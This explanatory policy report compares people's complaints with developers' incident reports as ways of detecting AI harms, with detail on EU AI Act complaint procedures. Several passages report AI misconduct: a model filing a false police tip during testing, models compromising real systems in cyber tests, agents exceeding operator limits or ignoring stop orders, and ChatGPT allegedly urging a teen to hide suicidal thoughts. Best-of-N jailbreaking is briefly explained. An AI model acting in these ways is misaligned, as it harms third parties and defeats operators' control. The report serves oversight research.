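# Complaints from people harmed by AI and incident reports from AI developers: what each can detect

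## What the two channels are and who argues for each

Public authorities find out about failures of artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. A person harmed by an AI system can complain, alone or through an organisation that acts for them, or the company that built the system can report the failure. In Europe, digital-rights and consumer groups campaigned for a right to complain while the European Union was writing its AI Act, the general law on AI that it adopted in 2024. Much of the support for reporting by developers has come from researchers who worry about severe harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

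Suppose a welfare agency uses software to score claims and refuses someone a disability benefit because of a low score. The claimant can show an authority the refusal letter and explain their circumstances, perhaps with help from an advice charity. The agency could also raise the matter, but it may well think the refusal was correct. The company that sold the software may never learn that the claimant exists. The human rights organisation Amnesty International investigated the Danish welfare authority Udbetaling Danmark, which uses AI tools to flag individuals, and warned of discrimination against disabled people, migrants and people on low incomes. JURIST's *UK use of AI in digital welfare system sparks human rights concerns* (2025) describes a similar Amnesty warning about British benefits.

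In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, says Anthropic found out what had happened in late September. Only the company was in a position to report the incident. The police had the false tip in their records but had no reason to connect it with an AI test, and the victim's family had no information about it.

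### Terms

An affected person is anyone whom an AI system harms or whose case it helps to decide, even if they never used the system or knew it was there. In EU law, the provider is the company that puts an AI system or model on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. In the benefit example, the welfare agency is the deployer and its software supplier is the provider. "Developer" is a looser, mostly American word for a company that builds a model or system.

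The word "user" can leave out people harmed by AI. In the debate over the draft AI Act, it meant the deployer, so a benefit claimant was not a user, and the text had no other term for them. Computer Weekly reported that in March 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed amendments that would have recognised "affected persons" as actors in their own right. American proposals tend to use "user" for a person who types into a chatbot, which also leaves out the claimant.

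A complaint is an allegation, made to an authority, that an AI system has done harm or that somebody has broken the law. The person making it usually wants an investigation, a corrected decision or compensation. An incident report describes an event so that others can act on it or learn from it, and it need not accuse anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large developers, defines incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* as a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. Under that definition, information flows one way, typically from industry to government. Specialists do not agree on what the reports are for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that a report could carry enough detail for someone to work out the causes, or it could merely flag an event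 that deserves a closer look. A form designed only to flag events will not collect enough detail to work out the causes.

In the ordinary sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some official definitions differ. In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance on incidents in the training and testing of "super intelligence" agents, the current administration's term for advanced AI systems that act on their own. *Key Practices* defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition does not require harm, and Hoefer points out that such an event counts even if it affects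 no one outside the company. A control near miss is an event that stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The definition of an incident determines what gets recorded. If the definition requires harm, the Philadelphia tip was a near miss, because it got no further than the spam folder. The tip may well be a full incident if the definition requires loss of control instead, depending on what limits Anthropic had set for the task. The benefit refusal was plainly a harm if the decision was wrong, but it was not a control incident, because the software did what the agency wanted.

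### The case for complaints

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act gave individuals no rights of their own. BEUC, the umbrella body of Europe's consumer organisations, objected in *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), which called for a right to complain to a national authority or go to court. *Ensure rights and redress for people impacted by AI systems* (2022) makes the fullest version of the argument. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, drafted it with Access Now and seven other organisations.

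EDRi's first argument in that paper concerned redress. Without a route to it in the AI Act itself, EDRi argued, people would have to rely on older law, which puts a heavy burden of proof on those who know least about the system. Data protection law covers only personal data, and its rules on automated decisions cover only those that are "solely" automated, so they might not cover a refusal that an official signs after glancing at a score. Discrimination law protects a limited list of characteristics, and claimants find it hard to prove indirect discrimination by a machine. A complaint would bring in an authority that could ask questions the claimant is unable to ask.

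EDRi also saw that many people would never complain because they do not know that software helped make the decision. The groups therefore asked for a duty to inform people alongside the right to complain. BEUC has continued to make this argument, and its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) treats the Act's right to an explanation as essential to enforcement and redress.

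A second argument concerns independence from the company. EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* reports that 150 organisations signed a joint statement in July 2023, as the EU institutions began to negotiate the final text. The signatories of Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* opposed a clause that would let developers judge for themselves whether their systems were risky enough to fall under the strict rules. They warned that larger companies would have a reason to under-classify their own products. BEUC's *AI Act* (2023), a letter to the negotiators, made the same objection and also demanded that consumers be able to take an authority to court if it fails to do its job. The dispute was about risk classes, not incident reports, but the same reasoning applies to a company that must decide whether an event in its own product counts as an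 incident.

The third argument is about harms that a company would not think of as incidents. EDRi's examples include unjustified surveillance, discrimination, breaches of the presumption of innocence, and wrong decisions about welfare, jobs and schooling. A system can cause most of these harms while working as designed, with no crash or error for an engineer to notice. Some have no single victim who could show a loss. Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and of national human rights institutions, therefore asked in *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards* (2023) that such bodies be able to complain in their own name and without an identifiable victim. This matters for a bias that shows up only across thousands of decisions.

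The campaign partly succeeded, as the final Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products against EU law. In Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis with EDRi, Access Now and others, the coalition judged that this right "lacks teeth" and regretted that public interest organisations had no express right to complain. The analysis now looks too pessimistic on that last point. The European Commission's *Recital 170* gives the right to any natural or legal person with grounds to suspect a breach. In *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), two lawyers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, read the right as open even to people and organisations the system has not affected.

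Their own, more damaging criticism is that the authority has no duty to answer or investigate a complaint, and that no court oversees what it does. If they are right, the Act delivers least on the argument its advocates put first. A complaint can still alert an authority to a harm, but the person who sends it may get nothing back.

### The case for developer reporting

The argument for reports from developers starts from the fact that they have information the public lacks. When Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues wrote *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), public knowledge of AI failures came largely from collections of news stories and volunteers' submissions. The best known of these, the AI Incident Database, then held more than 2,000 reports. It covered tangible harms from systems already in use, but left out near misses, known weaknesses and risks that developers could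 foresee. Kolt and colleagues considered this a serious gap because the worst harms from AI may not have happened yet.

They proposed that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, the results of safety tests before and after release, dangerous capabilities, and incidents, including near misses. Other developers and independent experts would also see the material on risks and safeguards, but only governments would see commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models. Developers would receive information only if they contributed some. They hoped this would spread awareness of risks, press companies to improve their practices, and give governments enough information to regulate sensibly.

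Very little in this scheme could come from a complaint, because a training run has no customers and a test result that alarms a company's engineers has harmed nobody. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models, including a research model it never meant for general release, had compromised the real systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

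*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers have access to their systems and complete documentation of them, but weak incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders. Kolt and colleagues, three of whom did the work at Google DeepMind, also expected companies to be reluctant to share information. Their remedies, listed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary from one co-author's institute, IAPS, include anonymised reports, protection from legal liability for companies that take part, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Affected people neither send nor receive information in this framework, and the civil society members it includes are there as technical experts.

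The companies that would have to file such reports accept mandatory reporting in principle but want its scope to be narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's brief distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, which it describes as a continuing and largely voluntary exchange among companies, researchers and governments. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum thinks mandatory reports should cover only events that meet specific thresholds, and that the companies required to report should help write the definitions. Near misses would mostly be shared voluntarily. The Forum argues that broad definitions would bury serious cases under trivial ones, that vague definitions would lead companies to report inconsistently, and that companies may share less with one another if doing so can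 trigger a legal duty to report.

The Forum has an interest in this answer, since its members would benefit from a short list of reportable events. But California's 2025 report on frontier AI also raises the concern about noise. The two sides disagree about near misses. Kolt and colleagues wanted governments to receive reports of them, and Hoefer notes that GovAI, the research centre where Anderljung works, has more recently recommended expanding reporting regimes to cover them. The three US agencies have opened channels for near misses but left their use voluntary, which is close to what the Forum wants. The White House has taken a harder line on actual incidents. In October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose them immediately.

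### Proposals for both

Few people who argue for one channel reject the other outright, and some want to combine them. The most developed case for combining them comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics and policy experts in September 2024 for advice on governing AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting, a term from medicine for systematically collecting reports of things that go wrong. The law would require developers to report and allow users to do so. The report notes that this split is typical of existing systems, which usually require businesses to report and let the public do so voluntarily. The US cybersecurity agency CISA already takes mandatory and voluntary reports through a single web portal.

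Their main reason is that a hybrid gathers the most evidence. Regulators could learn of harms that nobody had thought to list in advance, and could pass reports to whichever agency already has power over the matter. They base this on experience in other fields, since no government had yet run such a system for AI. They acknowledge that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, which is a reason to want a second source. More reports also mean more work, and they cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost billions of dollars over ten years. They therefore advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, which puts them closer to the Forum than to Kolt and colleagues.

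The hybrid also leaves out part of what each camp cares about most. Bommasani and colleagues designed it for events after a model's release, so a test that goes wrong inside a company would fall outside it. They even suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from some reporting by testing its model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. That idea looks harder to defend after a summer in which the tests themselves caused the incidents. The voluntary half of the recommendation, meanwhile, refers to "downstream users". Bommasani and colleagues mention elsewhere that a system may let any impacted party report, but a state that copied the recommendation word for word could leave the benefit claimant with no way to do so.

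Even with a form, the claimant would be contributing evidence rather than making a complaint. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that transparency does not by itself bring redress. The claimant's report might help an agency notice that a scoring system was failing disabled people, but the claimant would still have to go elsewhere to get the refusal overturned.

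## What affected people and developers are each able to observe

When scoring software contributes to the refusal of a benefit, the claimant and the company that sold the software have very little knowledge in common. The claimant knows about the refusal, the facts about their health that it didn't account for, and the rent that went unpaid afterwards. The company has an input, a score and a time, if it receives any data. So a complaint can include only what the claimant knows, while a developer's report depends mostly on what the company has recorded.

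### Outcomes on one side, records on the other

Affected people know the context best, including circumstances that the software may never have received as data and what happened later offline. But they have no other cases to compare theirs with, so a refusal looks much the same to them whether the software mistreats disabled people in general or an official made a single mistake.

Developers can compare millions of cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes how they screen the text going into and out of their models with classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as harmful and harmless. The fastest classifiers run while the user waits. Slower, more thorough ones recheck what the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs can find failures that the real-time checks missed. Developers also have the results of their own tests, which outsiders usually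 don't see.

This lets a company produce figures that no affected person could. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods improved. When an event is rare, even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than true ones. For example, if 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will produce 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 false ones. A reviewer would have to read more than eight flagged conversations, on average, to find one real case. Raising the threshold for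 a flag would reduce the number of conversations to review but miss more people.

A company and a family can know different things about the same event, as the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, in April 2025 shows. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for Raine's parents in their lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the company's systems tracked his decline over months and never stopped it. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports the suit's claim that those systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The parents also allege that ChatGPT urged their son to hide his thoughts from the family. If they are right, the family had no warning before his mother found him dead, although the company had received warnings for months. But the death itself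 would not appear in any log, because usage data does not distinguish a user who has died from one who has lost interest in the product.

What a developer finds also depends on what it thinks to look for, since it is unlikely to build a classifier for a harm it has not considered. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared 2,672 model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its risks, with harms recorded in the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as model limitations and bias. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which the cards under-represented. The comparison is only indirect evidence about detection, because a model card is not a monitoring plan and the database leans towards events that made the news.

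### The chain behind a complaint

A complaint reaches an authority only if the affected person notices the harm, links it to an AI system, knows where to complain and then files. Each step has some probability, given that the earlier steps happened, and multiplying the four gives the chance that one harmed person complains. The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no real system. Suppose that half of those harmed notice, that one in five of them suspects AI, that one in ten of those knows where to go, and that one in ten of those files a complaint:

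p = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the system harms 10,000 people, the authority can expect about ten complaints. For smaller groups it makes more sense to ask how likely it is that anyone complains at all. If N people suffer harm and each decides independently, the chance of at least one complaint is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each harmed person independently has a 0.1% chance of complaining, the chance of at least one complaint from 50 harmed people is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. That chance reaches 50% with roughly 700 harmed people and 95% with about 3,000. An internal event that harms no outsider has no chance of producing a complaint, however simple the complaint form is.

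The chance of a complaint reaching the authority therefore depends far more on the number of people harmed than on how dangerous the event was. Severity matters only insofar as it changes p, because people notice a death or a lost home and have more reason to pursue it. Improving a weak step can also be worthwhile. If a duty to inform people, of the kind EDRi wanted, raised the share who connect the harm with AI from 20% to 80%, p would quadruple. The 10,000 would then file about 40 complaints, and the chance of hearing from any of the 50 would rise to about 18%. The authority would still miss most small incidents. In practice, the obstacles at each step, including fear and a lack of time, differ between groups.

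Those differences break the formula's assumption of independence. Harmed people often live in the same town, work for the same employer or rely on the same advice charity, so they tend to complain or stay silent together. Suppose, again for illustration, there is a one-in-ten chance that a local adviser understands the problem. Each person's chance of complaining is 1% if the adviser understands it and zero otherwise. The average chance is still 0.001, so the expected number of complaints from 10,000 people is still ten. But nine times out of ten the authority receives no complaints, whereas under the formula at least one is almost certain. An authority that treats a lack of complaints as evidence of safety could therefore be badly wrong, even when 10,000 people have been harmed.

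Publicity also undermines the assumption. When a newspaper reports the first complaint, other people recognise their own experience and write in. The count may then jump from one to several hundred without any change in the system. The publicity makes later complaints more likely but doesn't affect the chance of receiving the first one.

### The chain behind a developer's report

A developer's report also depends on four steps. The company has to log the event, flag it, judge it reportable and send the report. With illustrative probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, about 4% of events would reach an authority. A company can report an event that affects nobody outside it as easily as any other, which is a major advantage over complaints. If the company keeps no log, however, no events will be reported this way.

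Repeated failures also raise the chance of an incident report less than they raise the chance of a complaint. The same classifier, with the same blind spot, examines every event, and the same few people apply the same reading of the rules. If 10,000 events each had an independent 4% chance of being reported, an authority would almost certainly hear about some of them. But a company that decides once that a type of failure is not reportable may never report it, however often it happens.

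A developer's process for reporting threats can fail even after its automated system has detected a warning sign. In June 2025, OpenAI's system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, for human review. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said that it banned the account but did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" it required before contacting the police. In February 2026, the police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people and injured about 25, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

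The company was deciding whether to call the police, not whether to file an incident report with an AI regulator, but the steps are the same. It had logged, flagged and reviewed the activity, and the decision then depended on whether the activity met a threshold, which the reviewers had to judge from what the user had typed. The future victims could not have complained, because they had no way of knowing the conversations existed.

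Some thresholds exclude a whole category of cases by design. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that reviewers might refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that the company was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. There are good reasons for that choice, but it means that even a very confident self-harm flag would not have led to a police referral.

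### What one company's incident records show

Measurements of either chain are scarce. The closest for a large AI service come from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. The study covered hundreds of thousands of incidents that involved a generative AI service, such as Azure OpenAI, or had a term like "GPT" in the title, excluding any that engineers were still working on. For comparison, it included an equal number of incidents from Microsoft's other cloud services.

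People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the incidents in other services, and automated monitors detected the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the generative AI services being less mature, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview and many of their monitors came from tools for other kinds of software. The false alarm rate was 6.6% for people and 11.0% for monitors, but people's reports were more likely to go to the wrong team first, and engineers took longer to resolve them.

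*Open Problems* fairly cites the 38.3% as evidence of gaps in automated monitoring, then turns almost at once to harms that only affected individuals can report. The figure does not show how much a company learns from the public, because Chen and colleagues group together humans "such as engineers and customers" and do not say how many belonged to each group. Microsoft's own staff may account for much of the total. A cloud service's customers are largely organisations that rent computing or build products on it. A person whose benefit claim fails because of such a product has no obvious way to open a ticket in Microsoft's system.

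Most of the incidents were unlike anything a rights authority would investigate. Chen and colleagues classified the symptoms of a smaller set of high-severity cases. Nearly half (49.8%) were slow or failing services, and 35.7% were failures to deploy a model or the resources it needed. Only 14.5% concerned bad output, including the 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. Users often found output problems first, which fits the idea that people can more easily judge whether an answer is wrong than whether a server is overloaded.

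The study shows that a well-equipped company's monitors missed a large share of the incidents it eventually recorded. It cannot show how many incidents nobody noticed, because those never entered the database. The records also come from one company and end in early 2024, and monitoring may well have improved since then.

### Where developers' sight ends

A developer can monitor a model closely while it runs on the developer's own servers. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this makes it harder for developers to observe incidents, and that reporting should therefore extend along the whole supply chain. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models,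 running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. If criminals released such a worm, the model's developer would have no prompts to examine. The owners of the infected machines would see the damage but might never learn that an AI model was involved.

Even developers may keep records for only a short time. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company's logs for detecting abuse by business and software customers can hold prompts, responses and classifier results, normally for up to 30 days. Approved customers can keep their content out of these logs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a similar arrangement, zero data retention, under which the company stores no prompts or responses after returning an answer. Customers have good reason to want this, since they may handle health records or confidential business plans.

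Under zero retention, classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but they cannot connect it with earlier ones. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, for example when an agent keeps going after its user tells it to stop. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, each of which may look harmless on its own, hoping that one will get past the safeguards.

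The two companies have chosen different remedies. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had none. One gap is that the cloud provider keeps the retained data when customers use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Another is that eligible customers can temporarily return to zero retention for some of these models in their internal business applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

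OpenAI has been testing an automated check that works across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys only the customer holds. The company would receive a signal showing the type and severity of the activity, but its staff could not read the conversation. This arrangement protects the customer's secrets, and the signal might well be enough to justify suspending an account. But the signal would be a poor basis for an incident report that has to explain what went wrong, unless the customer agreed to share more.

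Short retention also means that logs may be deleted before anyone complains. If someone learns of a wrong decision three months later, a 30-day log is already gone, and the deployer may have the only record. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the AI Act normally requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. An investigator would therefore often do better to start with the welfare agency than with the company that trained the model.

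Many effects of AI never appear in any log. A fraudster may ask a chatbot for a polite letter about an unpaid invoice, and the company's records will show only an ordinary request. The pensioner who pays the invoice knows about the loss but not about the chatbot. *Open Problems* compared the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly mentioned downstream attribution, which means tracing AI activity or output after it leaves the developer. NVIDIA, for example, describes watermarks in generated content. Only six developers explicitly described channels for people to report problems. The companies may do more than they publish.

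### Which events each channel can catch

The table sorts seven kinds of event by who can notice them. It describes typical cases, and bold type marks the events that both affected people and the developer may miss.

| Event | What affected people can see | What the developer can see | Channel that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual wrongful decision | The outcome, and often why it is wrong | At most an ordinary-looking input and score | Complaints |
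| Diffuse small harm | A loss too small to pursue, or no clear loss | A pattern in its overall figures, if it measures the right thing | **Often neither** |
| Harm the victim cannot see | Nothing | Little, unless somebody tests for it | **Usually neither** |
| Misuse against a third party | The result, if it reaches them | The request, if the model runs on its servers | Either or both; **neither if the model runs elsewhere and the victim never finds out** |
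| Internal loss of control | Nothing, unless the effects spread outside | The agent's actions, if it logs and reviews them | Developer reporting |
| Theft of model weights | Nothing | Signs of intrusion or copying, if its security team finds them | Developer reporting; **neither if the theft goes unnoticed** |
| Near miss | Seldom anything | A flagged exchange or a failed test | Mostly developer reporting; **neither if no log exists** |

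The two channels overlap most when people misuse AI against third parties. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, describe how people used xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 to generate millions of sexualised images of women and children without consent. Some of the people pictured could complain once they had seen an image, but others may still not know that one exists. xAI was processing the requests, so it could detect the misuse without waiting for a complaint. If the same people had used an open-weight model at home, only the victims could have reported the misuse.

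Diffuse harms are harder to detect. *Open Problems* concludes that providers and deployers may be unable to detect some of them, which leaves detection entirely to reports from affected individuals. But each of those individuals has little reason to report the harm. Suppose a pricing tool overcharges a million customers by 50 cents each. The total is $500,000, yet hardly anyone will complain about 50 cents. The developer could find the overcharge in its aggregate data, but only if it knew the correct price.

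Encouraging complaints may not reveal harms that the affected people cannot see. A job applicant whom a ranking tool wrongly places 400th hears nothing from the employer, just like the other unsuccessful applicants. The employer, as the deployer, could compare how often the tool selects people from different groups, and an outside researcher could submit matched applications that differ in one detail. These tests can reveal a bias without identifying everyone who lost an interview because of it.

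People other than those affected and the developer also need to report near misses. For example, an employee of the deployer who stops an agent just before it deletes the wrong files may be the only person who knows how close it came. The developer may have a record, but *Open Problems* found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

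Other fields collect incident reports from a wider range of people. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an emergency-room study in which healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, while patients, families and hospital risk managers identified others. They also cite research on collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States, which estimated that 91% of such strikes reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Staff of the regulator's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all the reports and added detail to another 7% already submitted by others. For AI, the equivalent groups might be a welfare agency's caseworkers or a cloud provider's engineers, who are neither the people harmed nor the model's developers.

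## How a complaint under the EU AI Act is filed and handled

Suppose that in December 2026 a woman finds a nude picture of herself that a stranger made with a large social network's built-in chatbot. She can complain under Article 85 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. People the system has not harmed can also complain, so a friend or a women's organisation could file instead if she does not want to use her own name.

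The complaint has to concern a breach of the Act, so the picture alone is not enough. Many of the Act's most important rules do not apply yet.

### Which rules a complaint can rely on

The woman can rely on a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the ban, which concerns systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended for that purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Her complaint would be about the chatbot's provider, not the stranger, because the Act does not count people who use AI privately as deployers. The people whose images Grok users generated in January 2026, before the ban took effect, probably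 cannot invoke it for what happened then.

The claimant who was refused benefits because of a software score is in a much weaker position. The Act classes systems that help decide on public benefits as high-risk, along with those used for hiring and credit scoring. The duties for such systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to the preamble, the main reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time.

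The deadline is even later for systems already in service before the new date, provided nobody significantly changes their design. Under those conditions, the welfare agency and its supplier would have until 2 August 2030 to make the agency's software comply, while a private company would have no final deadline for its hiring tool.

| Rules | Date they apply from | Can a complaint rely on them in December 2026? |
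|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Transparency duties, such as disclosing that a chatbot is AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk uses such as benefits, hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | No |
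| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest | No |

The delay also makes it harder for people to discover that they have grounds for complaint. The postponed rules include the deployer's duty to keep logs and its duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case, which is close to what EDRi had asked for. A claimant could instead accuse the agency of social scoring, but an ordinary mistaken refusal is unlikely to fall under that ban, which covers only harmful treatment that is disproportionate to someone's behaviour or occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

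### Finding the right authority

The woman's complaint should go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act at EU level. Under the amended Article 75, the Office alone supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. It also supervises AI inside the very large platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers. The trade news site PPC Land lists Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search among the services covered.

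If the stranger had used a small company's app built on somebody else's model, a national market surveillance authority would be responsible. National authorities also remain responsible for several kinds of system, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts, even when one company made both the system and the model.

A single case can fall under both the AI Office and a national authority. Suppose an employer rejects job applicants with the help of a chatbot whose provider also trained the underlying model. The AI Office supervises the provider, but the national authority supervises the employer, because the Office's exclusive powers do not extend to outside deployers. An applicant who cannot tell whether the chatbot or the employer was at fault may have to complain to both. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents further complicate this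 division of supervision and could delay intervention.

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page describes individuals' complaints as "an essential contribution" to enforcement, but in some countries there was no obvious national authority to complain to. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, including a single point of contact. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list contained eight contacts for 27 countries. The country list on the Commission's page marked three of the eight, those for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting final adoption at national level. It gave no contact for several countries, including Germany, France and Poland. An authority in those countries may still accept complaints, but a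 member of the public would struggle to find out which one.

Denmark still had no working complaint route when the transparency rules took effect in August 2026. The newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the ministry responsible was still working out which authorities would supervise the rules. The previous government had introduced a bill, but it lapsed when the country held an election in March, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the coming parliamentary year. Johan Busse, chair of the Danish Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who came across an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The Danish industry federation was also unhappy that companies had to follow the rules with no authority to advise them.

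### Filing with the AI Office

To complain to the AI Office, the woman fills in an online form. She must name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail. She can write in any official EU language and attach documents, such as the picture and a screenshot showing where it came from. The European Commission states that the form is not anonymous and requires contact details. Only people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer can report anonymously, through a separate whistleblower tool.

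The form does not cover breaches of the Act's rules for general-purpose models, national law or other EU laws, so she would have to take a data protection claim elsewhere. If the Office thinks a national market surveillance authority or a fundamental-rights body should handle the complaint, it may forward the complaint with her agreement. She receives a reference number, and the Office promises to tell her if the complaint falls outside its remit. The Commission's page contains no similar promise to tell her what happens to a complaint within the Office's remit.

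Her name could also be exposed later. The Office treats complaints as confidential, but a company under investigation has a right to access the case file. Draft procedural rules would allow this access only through the company's outside advisers, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft safeguards but asks for stronger protection for third parties who supply information. Someone complaining about an employer's or a school's AI system may have more to fear from exposure than someone complaining about a distant technology company.

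The route is about four months old, and no outcome of an Article 85 complaint appears to have become public. The Office has, however, begun to use its powers over providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent them its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026. The public form does not cover these models, so the requests provide little evidence of how the Office treats complaints from the public.

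### What the authority owes the complainant

Authorities must take complaints "into account" in their market surveillance and handle them under their own procedures. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, requires an authority to have a procedure for following up complaints and to consider them, alongside media reports and a company's past record, when choosing what to inspect. Legally, the woman's complaint is therefore closer to a tip than a claim. The Act sets no deadline for dealing with it and, as Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point out, imposes no duty to investigate or reply.

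The AI Office can act on an Article 85 complaint before it opens a formal investigation. It can demand information, inspect premises and order a provider to preserve data. An early preservation order could be decisive when a company deletes its logs after 30 days, but only if an official reads the complaint in time.

Once an investigation begins, the provider has rights that the complainant lacks. The Office must send the provider preliminary findings before deciding that it broke the rules. The provider can offer commitments, and the Office may make these binding and close the case without asking the woman whether they solve her problem. Any fine goes into the EU budget. The Office has to publish its decisions, including those that accept commitments, so she could read the result. But it need not publish anything if it never opens an investigation.

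National authorities get a better answer than individuals do. When an authority has sound reasons to suspect a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to look into it. The Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. The woman might therefore benefit from sending her evidence to her national authority too and asking it to make such a request. The authority can decline, and if it agrees, the Office must reply to the authority's contact point, not to her.

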